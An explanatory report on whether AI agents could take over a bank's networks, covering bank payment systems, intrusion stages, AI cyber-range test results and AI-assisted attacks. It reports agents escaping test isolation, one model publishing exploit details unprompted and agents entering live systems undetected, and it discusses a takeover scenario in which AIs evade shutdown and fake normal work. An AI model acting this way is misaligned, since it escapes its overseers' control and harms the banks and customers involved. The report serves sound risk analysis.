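# Could an AI system take over a bank's computers, and what would stop it?

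## What would it mean to take over a bank's computers?

AI systems can already break into some computer networks and take control of them without a person guiding each step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that two OpenAI models did this in a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Attackers using AI have also caused unauthorised payments at Indian banks, according to a warning from India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) covered in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Neither finding shows that an AI could take over a well-defended bank at will. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*,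 cautioned that the AISI test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Controlling a bank's computers also does not by itself give an attacker control of its money, because a payment has to pass checks in several separate systems, some of which the bank does not own.

The AI system in this report is an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it plans and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents that worry banks most run on frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. A takeover means unauthorised administrative control of a network, enough to read, change or stop what its systems do. A takeover is lasting if the intruder can keep that control despite attempts to end it.

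### The systems inside a bank

Most bank employees work on an office network much like any other company's, with laptops, email, shared files and a directory that records who may log in to what. Customers reach the bank in other ways, through online banking, mobile apps, cash machines, branches and contact centres. Joerg Osterrieder's course slides, *Lesson 38 Core Banking* (2025), place these "upstream" of the bank's central system, and card processing, risk management, regulatory reporting and the payment networks "downstream" of it.

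That central system is the core banking system. The Kansas City Fed's *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* describes it as the back-end technology that processes daily transactions and updates accounts and records. It includes the ledger, which records balances. When an app shows a customer £2,000, the figure comes from an entry in the ledger, not from cash set aside for her. A course text from Digital AI Finance explains that deposits, loans, payments and foreign exchange all share this ledger, so replacing any one part takes careful coordination with the others, and banks tend to modernise piecemeal. Many American institutions still run cores up to 40 years old, on mainframes programmed in outdated languages, and most rely on an outside provider for them.

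Old and unusual code may give banks some protection because few attackers know it, but AI could weaken that protection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund argue that advanced AI can find and exploit flaws in legacy software written in languages that human attackers find hard to read. They also list AI's more limited effectiveness against bespoke systems as a mitigating factor, so some protection may remain.

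To pay someone at another bank, a bank needs a payment gateway, which turns an instruction into a message that systems outside the bank accept. For large and international payments, the message usually travels over Swift, a network that banks own jointly. Swift carries the messages but doesn't move the money (Osterrieder, 2026). The money moves when a central bank changes the balances that the two banks hold with it. A payment between banks becomes final at settlement, which in Britain happens in the Bank of England's real-time gross settlement system. The Bank describes this as "final and risk-free settlement" (*Payment and settlement*). Banks communicate with that system through Swift, according to an older Bank of England document, *RTGS and CHAPS service description*.

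All of this involves outside suppliers, so an intruder can start from a supplier's computers instead of the bank's. Adrian and colleagues point to the cloud services, operating systems, open-source software and messaging networks that financial firms share. One flaw in a shared component exposes many banks at once, and a failure at one big provider can disrupt all its clients at the same time.

### One transfer, step by step

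Suppose a customer in Britain sends £250,000 to her solicitor to buy a house, and the payment goes through CHAPS, the country's high-value payment system. Banks differ in the details, but the route is roughly as follows.

She logs in to the app with a password and a code from her phone. These are credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that a system uses to recognise a user or program. She then approves the payment. Some banks use dynamic linking at this step, which ties the authentication code to a specific amount, as an industry executive explained in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026). A thief who captures the code cannot use it for a larger payment.

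The app passes her instruction to the core banking system, which checks the ledger to see whether the account is open and holds enough money. Screening software checks the payee against sanctions lists and compares the payment with her usual habits. A sum this large may also exceed the limit for automatic release. If it does, dual control applies, which means two people or systems must separately approve an action. One employee checks the payment and another releases it. The core system then deducts the money from her balance.

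Next the gateway builds the message and has it signed to show the other side that it came from this bank. Many banks keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds secret keys and signs or decrypts data without revealing them. An intruder who controls the gateway might still get the device to sign a false message, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere. According to *CHAPS Payments*, from the payment company Spark's glossary, Swift holds the message and forwards it to the Bank of England, whose system checks that the sending bank has enough in its settlement account. If it does, the central bank debits the sending bank and credits the receiving bank, and the payment is final. The solicitor's bank then adds the money to his account. Later, staff at both banks reconcile their own books with the central bank's statement and investigate any differences.

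Most of these checks compare one record with another. The central bank checks the sending bank's funds, not whether a customer asked for the payment. So an intruder who changes the right record early on may get a false payment through even if every later check works. CERT-In described something similar in India, where attackers altered business records or approval relationships and then used the legitimate payment process. The agency did not disclose how much money they took.

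### How an intrusion proceeds

An intruder seldom starts on the machine they are after. They usually get into one machine first, obtain credentials, move to other machines, gain administrative control, and then do what they came to do.

An attacker may first get in through a deceptive email, a stolen password, a supplier's connection or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and for which no patch exists yet. In principle, a maker can go further than patching and use formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, but few everyday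 systems have such a proof. The attacker has the advantage at this stage. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the defender must protect every system continuously, while the attacker needs only one way in.

An intruder who controls one employee's laptop is still far from controlling the bank's computers. The intruder searches the laptop for credentials that work on other machines and uses them to move through the network, which is called lateral movement. How far the intruder gets depends heavily on the network's layout. Segmentation divides a network so that control of one part does not give access to the others, which limits what Adrian and colleagues call the "blast radius", the maximum damage that one breach can do. In a flat network, which lacks these divisions, each new password may give access to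 a dozen more machines.

An intruder with the powers of the people who run the network has administrative control. On a typical office network, this means controlling the directory, which lets the intruder create users, change permissions and install software on any machine that relies on it. The intruder has then taken over the network, but not necessarily the bank. If the mainframe, payment gateway and backups each have their own administrators and credentials, the intruder has to break into each one separately. Meanwhile, the security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions and responds to them, may notice an odd login and disconnect the machine.

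This staged structure is one reason why AI is good at hacking. Aldasoro and colleagues note that every stage of an attack generates error messages, logs and code, which a model can read as text, and that the success or failure of one step immediately helps guide the next. Most office work doesn't provide such clear feedback. Defenders can use the same signals, and the bulletin notes that they may benefit too. The stages also let researchers measure progress. They test agents on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences, and count how many steps the agents complete. One AISI range has 32 steps, with milestones that include stealing credentials from a browser, exploiting a web application to gain higher privileges, establishing an advanced form of persistence, and taking over the full network. A model that can do any one of these is useful to a hacker.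 According to the bulletin, the turning point comes when a model can reliably link the steps and adapt them to the target with little human oversight.

### What an intruder could do with control

"Takeover" can mean quite different things for the bank and its customers, and the stages above do not lead to all of them equally.

| Outcome | Part of the bank it requires | What the intruder must manage |
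| --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing data | Any system, or any supplier, that stores customer records | Read the records and copy them out |
| Moving money | Approval records, the payment gateway or the Swift connection | Get a false instruction past the checks, and collect the money before anyone recalls it |
| Stopping service | Customer channels, the core system, or a supplier that both depend on | Switch off, lock or overload the machines |
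| Corrupting records | The core ledger, plus the copies that staff would compare it with | Change entries so that reconciliation does not expose them |
| Lasting control | The user directory and administrators' machines, often the backups too | Keep a way back in after staff change passwords and rebuild machines |

Stealing data requires the least of an attacker. In December 2026, Singapore's authorities issued an alert after thefts of customer data at two capital markets firms, Azalea Investment Management and UOB Kay Hian. Both firms said their assets remained safe. Stolen details can help a fraudster impersonate a customer, which is why Hong Kong's regulators had already warned about them, but impersonation is a separate crime, and the fraudster would have to get past other checks.

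A bank may shut down its own services after an attack. Khaleej Times reported that BRED Banque Populaire, a French cooperative lender, shut down its online banking and mobile app when an attack on 1 December 2026 exposed customers' personal details and account numbers, and that it began restoring access two days later. ING does this as policy. Its chief technology officer, Daniele Tonella, said in an interview summarised in PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) that the bank turns systems off "at the first smell of something not being exactly right", because it considers an intrusion a greater risk than losing a few hours' service. An outsider can therefore infer rather little from an outage about how far an intruder got. Serious disruption can also happen without an intruder. Adrian and colleagues cite the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's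 settlement services, and a 2023 technical fault at the Bank of England as cases where trouble in one system spread to core markets.

People fear that an intruder will move money, but the ability to do so doesn't simply grow with control of the bank's network. The Indian attackers worked through business applications and approval records, which can be done without controlling the whole network. In 2016, thieves sent false instructions over Swift from the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. But an intruder with every administrator's password on the office network may be unable to use any of them on the payment gateway.

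Corrupting a bank's records convincingly is hard because the central bank and other banks keep their own figures, and customers complain about errors. An intruder who only wants to cause confusion doesn't need the false records to be convincing. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions in payment and trading platforms can be hard to detect and unwind, and a bank unsure of its own balances might have to close its channels until it had worked out which copy of its records to trust. Lasting control, unlike the others, may have no visible effect for months, but an intruder could later use it to attempt any of them.

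### Who or what would be attacking

The familiar attacker is a person who uses AI as a tool. Aldasoro and colleagues list states that want intelligence or disruption, criminal groups that demand ransoms or commit fraud, firms that spy on competitors, and individuals who act for profit, notoriety or ideology. Some will want a model that nobody can take away, such as an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run its files, so its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

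An agent can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate task, by going beyond what the task allowed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that some developers' safety rules separate deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards of this sort. Such incidents have already happened. *Is your money safe when banks go AI?*, an opinion piece in Nepali Times, reports that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got past the controls isolating them from the internet and reached systems at Hugging Face, an outside platform. It also reports that CERT-In disclosed in October that agents under test had entered live systems at Indian organisations and read confidential records without being detected. In another test, Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that its developer Anthropic withheld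 from public release, escaped its test environment and published details of an exploit on public websites. Adrian and colleagues write that nobody had instructed it to do so. The most difficult case for a bank may be one of its own agents, because software that already holds credentials for customer data and internal tools can skip the early stages of an intrusion.

Many people hear "takeover" and picture an AI that pursues its own aims, which is the most speculative of the three. Writers on AI risk, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have argued that certain means serve almost any goal. A system can usually achieve more of its goal with extra computing power and money, and none of it if someone switches the system off. A bank has a good deal of both computing power and money.

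In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems would succeed if they turned against people, leaving aside why they might. He assumes only that a developer builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, not one that is cleverer than humans. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on estimates he borrowed, the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware to run more copies. Karnofsky thinks that unplugging servers would make things harder for the AIs but not hard enough, because they could look for servers safe from shutdown. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent machines for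 them. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's own servers and fake the signs of normal work while using the machines for something else, which is lasting control in the terms above.

But usefulness alone gives no system a reason to act. Karnofsky explicitly assumes both the hostile aim and the coordination between copies, and none of the incidents with overstepping agents establishes either. The claim that money and computers serve almost any aim also doesn't account for the difficulty and risk of getting them. An agent with a limited task gains little from a bank's servers and risks a shutdown that would end the task. Stealing from a bank is particularly easy to detect because people are employed to check its accounts for missing money. For most purposes, earning the money or asking for it would be a better plan.

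Karnofsky partly answers the objection by saying he expects AIs with such aims to behave until they could win together, much as people planning a revolt avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. This addresses the risk of getting caught, but it also makes an early, open raid on a bank less likely, and it doesn't show that AIs would have such aims. The objection is weakest against a quiet takeover, in which the intruder wants the machines more than the money and tries not to disturb anything. Defenders would have to find it by the same traces that a patient human spy leaves.

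## How much of an attack can AI systems carry out alone in tests?

The AISI test that two OpenAI models passed covered the middle of an attack. The models started inside the simulated network without a password and ended with administrative control of its research systems. There has been much less testing of whether AI systems can get in from outside, avoid detection by human defenders, and keep control once someone tries to take it back.

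Researchers use single exercises, exploits for real software, and whole simulated networks to measure how much of an attack AI systems can carry out alone. A high score on one kind of test does not reliably predict a high score on another.

### Single exercises

The smallest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. A tester plants a flaw in a system and hides text behind it, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve the text. Scoring requires no judgement because the model either retrieves the text or fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

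OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and did about as well. Drawing on AISI's results for 95 exercises at four levels of difficulty, Aldasoro and colleagues put the expert-level pass rates at 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than that gap, so the ranking means little. The two companies may have reached the same level at nearly the same time. Some sceptics cited the similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), but the scores fit the first explanation at least as well.

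These exercises leave out most of what makes a real intrusion hard. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists among the institute's reasons for building its own networks that existing exercises were unrealistic, not complex enough and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The exercises also reveal to the model that a flaw exists, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system that has no usable one.

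In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single network-attack exercises and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the same model failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network.

### Exploits for real software

A more demanding test uses vulnerabilities from real programs and requires the model to build a working exploit. Building an exploit is harder than finding the vulnerability, because far fewer vulnerabilities let an outsider control a program than crash it.

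GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An analysis of the model by noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives lower but more informative scores of 39.0% on a rebuilt ExploitBench that uses vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, which noze considers the hardest of the three tests.

Part of the drop from 100% to 39.0% may have occurred because the model learned from published explanations and patches for the older vulnerabilities during training. The newer set may also be harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations. A 39.0% success rate is still worrying for a bank, because it is least likely to have patched flaws from the past three months, and an attacker doesn't need to exploit all of them.

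Even a perfect score here would cover only one stage of an attack. Someone has already chosen the program and confirmed that it has a flaw, and the test ends when the exploit works. The model does not have to choose which of many machines is worth attacking, or what to do once it controls one.

### How quickly the scores have risen

AISI also uses its single exercises to measure the speed of progress. It rates each exercise by how long a human expert would need to complete it, then estimates the longest exercises a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this limit was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the institute had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

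The revision raised the implied annual growth in length from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold, because a length that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit that runs its own tests of task length.

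AISI's exercises are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, the success rates are too high to produce any estimate. The exercise lengths are also partly uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

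The trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. A stronger objection is that these results all come from small, self-contained puzzles, and the ability to take over a network may not improve as fast as the ability to solve them. AISI tests the ability to take over networks separately, on its cyber ranges.

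### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily account for the difference between three and six.

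A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement between the two versions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished the attack, while the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failure is weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment in particular, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

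Both ranges were easier targets than a bank because they had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. From its April test, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. The attacker's budget also mattered. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

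### Zero Energy

AISI then spent months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It published the results on 1 December 2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build the test and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design.

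The network has separate directory domains for corporate, management and research systems, so an administrator in one does not automatically have power in the others. Staff log in through single sign-on, which gives the company one place to control access. Administrators do privileged work from a dedicated workstation. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software automatically looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

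AISI did not plant a route through these defences. When testers plant a route, they know that the problem has a solution, and the model can reasonably proceed as if it does. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account. The scrambled form itself works as a credential, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, so an intruder who has it controls the domain. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

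Both of OpenAI's newest models reached the goal in every completed run. One GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
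| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

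How the models worked may matter more than how fast they were. On earlier ranges, a model could get far by applying known techniques in the right order. Zorz reports that on Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range.

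AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that it had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that the range took five months to design and build and was solved the first time AISI used it.

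GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably take over the Zero Energy network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. But because every run took place on the same network, the results are much weaker evidence of how many other hardened networks the model could take over.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

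The most serious flaw in the test was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their own machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), though the models still had no credentials. Security testers often choose such a position on purpose, because they assume someone will eventually get into any large company. Here it was an accident, and starting there means Zero Energy provides little evidence about breaking in from the internet. The next version will test starts outside and inside the network separately.

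The endpoint protection also ran without a security operations centre, and no person or AI system was there to respond to alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real team time to notice something. Tests with active defenders are needed to find out whether such teams do notice.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which make the public versions refuse advanced hacking requests. This was the right choice for testing what the models can do, but a criminal would first have to get around those safeguards or find a model without them.

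Two technical conditions helped the models by an unknown amount. The Windows systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of a machine. Its absence matters because the models' goal was to obtain a login secret.

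The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, and AISI acknowledges that a network without any is unusual. Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large company. Those last two differences probably made the test harder, because an attacker in a real company can deceive employees and look for a neglected server. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The models also had no internet access during the runs, so they couldn't look anything up. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve them.

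Irregular's evaluation, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but had no success against what Irregular calls fully hardened targets. Both organisations use the word "hardened", which has no standard meaning. Zero Energy had strong controls but also a misconfigured router, missing patches and one important protection switched off. Together, the two results suggest that the newest models can defeat a well-designed defence when the usual flaws remain, and that nobody has yet shown them doing so without those flaws. This is limited reassurance for a bank, because its network will have flaws too.

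OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by building working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability, apart from the head start.

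### Getting in and getting further

Despite the perfect record on one range, a much broader set of tests suggests that many models that get into a network don't go on to compromise the rest of it. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically built RangeBench, a collection of 1,148 small ranges based on known, public vulnerabilities. Each range has three layers, and the agent has to compromise a machine in one layer before it can reach the next. The researchers score each run at every layer, so they can see where the agent stops.

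The best of the four models tested, Kimi-K3, compromised the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. The weakest, GPT-5.6-Luna, compromised the first in 44.3% of runs and the third in 23.5%. Depending on the model, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got past the first machine failed to compromise the third. The entry point is the same in every comparison, so a harder first flaw cannot explain the decline.

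For these results, the researchers had told the models which services to attack and which vulnerabilities those services contained, and had given them any credentials they would need. Kimi-K3 finished 15.4% of runs when it had only an address and a goal, and 20.1% when it also had a map of the network. Knowing the weak points therefore helped far more than knowing the layout. A real intruder in a bank would usually have to find the weak points, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

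A larger network slowed the AI agents considerably but reduced their success only modestly. Jiang and colleagues kept the same three vulnerable machines and added harmless ones, raising the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50. Success fell by roughly 10 percentage points for every model, while the time per run rose by 71% to 84%. The extra time helps defenders only if they are monitoring the network.

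RangeBench's one-hour limit on each run probably exaggerates the failures. On the largest networks, the median run of two of the models lasted about an hour, so many of those agents ran out of time. Each model also had only one attempt at each range, and RangeBench did not test the Astra models or Mythos Preview. Its results therefore show how cheaper and weaker agents fail under a short time limit. They don't contradict Zero Energy, where the median successful run took more than 15 times as long. They do suggest that the strongest models differ from the rest in being able to continue after the first break-in, and that few models could do this in late 2026.

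### What an attack costs

The price of an attack affects who can attempt it and how often. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. They calculate that, at cloud prices, this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 on Zero Energy, a harder target than the ranges available when they wrote.

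Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. The estimate for Mythos Preview works out at $50 to $100 per million tokens, and the estimate for other frontier models at $10 to $20, while GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost about $2.30 per million. The number of tokens explains little of the difference, since 73.1 million is not far below 100 million.

Some of that gap comes from differences in companies' prices. Much of the rest probably comes from the kinds of tokens used. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier results at every step, so most of its tokens are input, which costs less than output, and providers commonly discount input that a model has recently processed. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute their range to the balance between input and output, but they don't publish the balance they assumed, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

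Their total also matches the maximum that AISI allowed per attempt on The Last Ones, so it may reflect that spending limit more than what a successful attack needs. It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If Mythos Preview used its whole budget each time and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each success would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. At 6 in 10, each would cost $8,000 to $17,000. For the Astra models on Zero Energy, the cost per success was almost the same as the cost per attempt.

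The $50 to $100 figure for cheap models needs the most caution. It is the price of 100 million tokens, and the estimate doesn't show that an attack using that many tokens would succeed. On RangeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished 36.2% of runs when given the targets and their flaws, and 8.1% when given only an address and a goal. The test networks were small, and the agent had to compromise only three machines, all with publicly known vulnerabilities.

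AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) treats that delay as a limited time for defenders to prepare before such abilities become available without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the same delay would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI.

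These sums exclude the attacker's other expenses, such as servers and a way into the target. But computing costs this low would deter few attackers. At $168 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, and each could target a different company.

### Keeping control

Zero Energy ended when a model submitted the right credential. An intruder who wants lasting control of a bank would still have to maintain access despite routine maintenance and deliberate efforts to remove it. People have sustained espionage campaigns for months or years under these conditions. No AI agent in AISI's ranges has had to work for more than a few days.

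Researchers use the term *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent* for a system that could run such a campaign from start to finish without people, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group. No such system exists so far as anyone has shown. It would need to be good at hacking, and also at something closer to running a small organisation:

- It would have to keep itself running, which means maintaining the computers and software that the model depends on.
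- It would have to obtain computing power, and money to pay for it, for as long as the operation lasted.
- If it worked as many copies, they would have to communicate and pursue the same plan, even after defenders had removed some of them.
- It would have to avoid detection and survive attempts to shut it down.
- It would have to adapt when the target changed its defences, and ideally get better at its work.

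There is little evidence on these abilities compared with hacking. Irregular's results show little progress from one model to the next in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion exercises, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra, the newer model, also scored 100% on network attacks and exploitation, so an agent can be excellent at taking over a network and still leave signs that defenders can detect.

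Small risks also accumulate in a long campaign, because one mistake in a bank can reveal the whole operation, whereas a failed attempt on a test range costs a few hundred dollars and the model starts again. If an agent has a 99% chance of going unnoticed on any one day, and the days are independent, its chance of going unnoticed for 180 days is 0.99 to the power of 180, or about 16%. Real days are not independent, since an intruder who has survived the first week may have found a good place to hide. Even so, a success rate that looks impressive for a single task may be inadequate for months of work.

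If the developer of a closed model noticed a long operation, it could also end it by closing the account. To survive this, an agent would need an open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed one, and enough specialised hardware to run it. Lasting control therefore depends on the progress of open-weight models, which is slower.

By late 2025, METR and AISI had measured that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in software engineering and every eight in cyber tasks. As a very rough extrapolation, models would complete tasks that take an expert a month half the time by between late 2028 and mid-2030, or sooner at the faster rates measured since. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for an intruder who must not fail, and the tasks behind both trends involve very little hiding, resource-gathering or coordination. A self-sustaining agent would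 have to wait for whichever of these skills develops last, and there may be no trend line for that skill yet.

An agent has to do far less itself if it has a human operator, who can rent the servers, pay the bills, restart the agent after a failure and decide when to stay quiet for a month. So people who use AI for the technical work may be able to sustain a takeover well before an AI could do so alone.

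## What have AI systems done to real networks?

In most known attacks that used AI, people chose the aim and left much of the hacking to the AI. Attackers who worked this way in 2025 and 2026 broke into government agencies and an IT supplier, stole customer records from South Korean banks, and sent unauthorised payments from Indian financial firms. As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed case shows an AI agent leading an intrusion that took control of a bank's ledger or payment gateway.

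### Help with preparation

Most of the attackers Anthropic has caught used AI more to prepare attacks than to carry them out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each user's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Claude helped 69% of the users develop tools, usually malware. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

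Guru and colleagues scored each user from 0 to 100 on how concerning their use of AI was. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more requests for work that is only useful inside a network, such as listing its user accounts.

The 54 users who moved laterally had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement a high weight. A user's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), so a bank can't assume that its most dangerous attackers will be the most expert ones.

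The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't appear in any developer's records, and attackers rarely say which tools they used.

### Letting AI do most of the work

The highest-scoring user in that study was a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. Knutsson writes in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that Anthropic's investigators noticed the group in mid-September 2025. It had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and a small number of the attempts succeeded. Guru and colleagues write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and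 they don't mention a bank among them.

Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected credentials, sorted the stolen data by value and left ways to get back in. At its busiest, it made several requests a second. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only a few times.

That percentage describes the amount of work, not its importance. The operators may have done only a tenth of the work, but they kept the major decisions, including who the victims were and what to take. They also couldn't rely on everything Claude reported, because it sometimes invented credentials or mistook public data for secrets.

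GTG-1002's methods were mostly ordinary. The group relied on open-source testing tools and used 30 techniques from the catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did. Standard precautions, such as patching software promptly and keeping administrator credentials separate, would therefore probably have obstructed it much as they obstruct a human intruder. The group stood out for the software it built around Claude, which let the model go from one stage to the next without waiting for a person.

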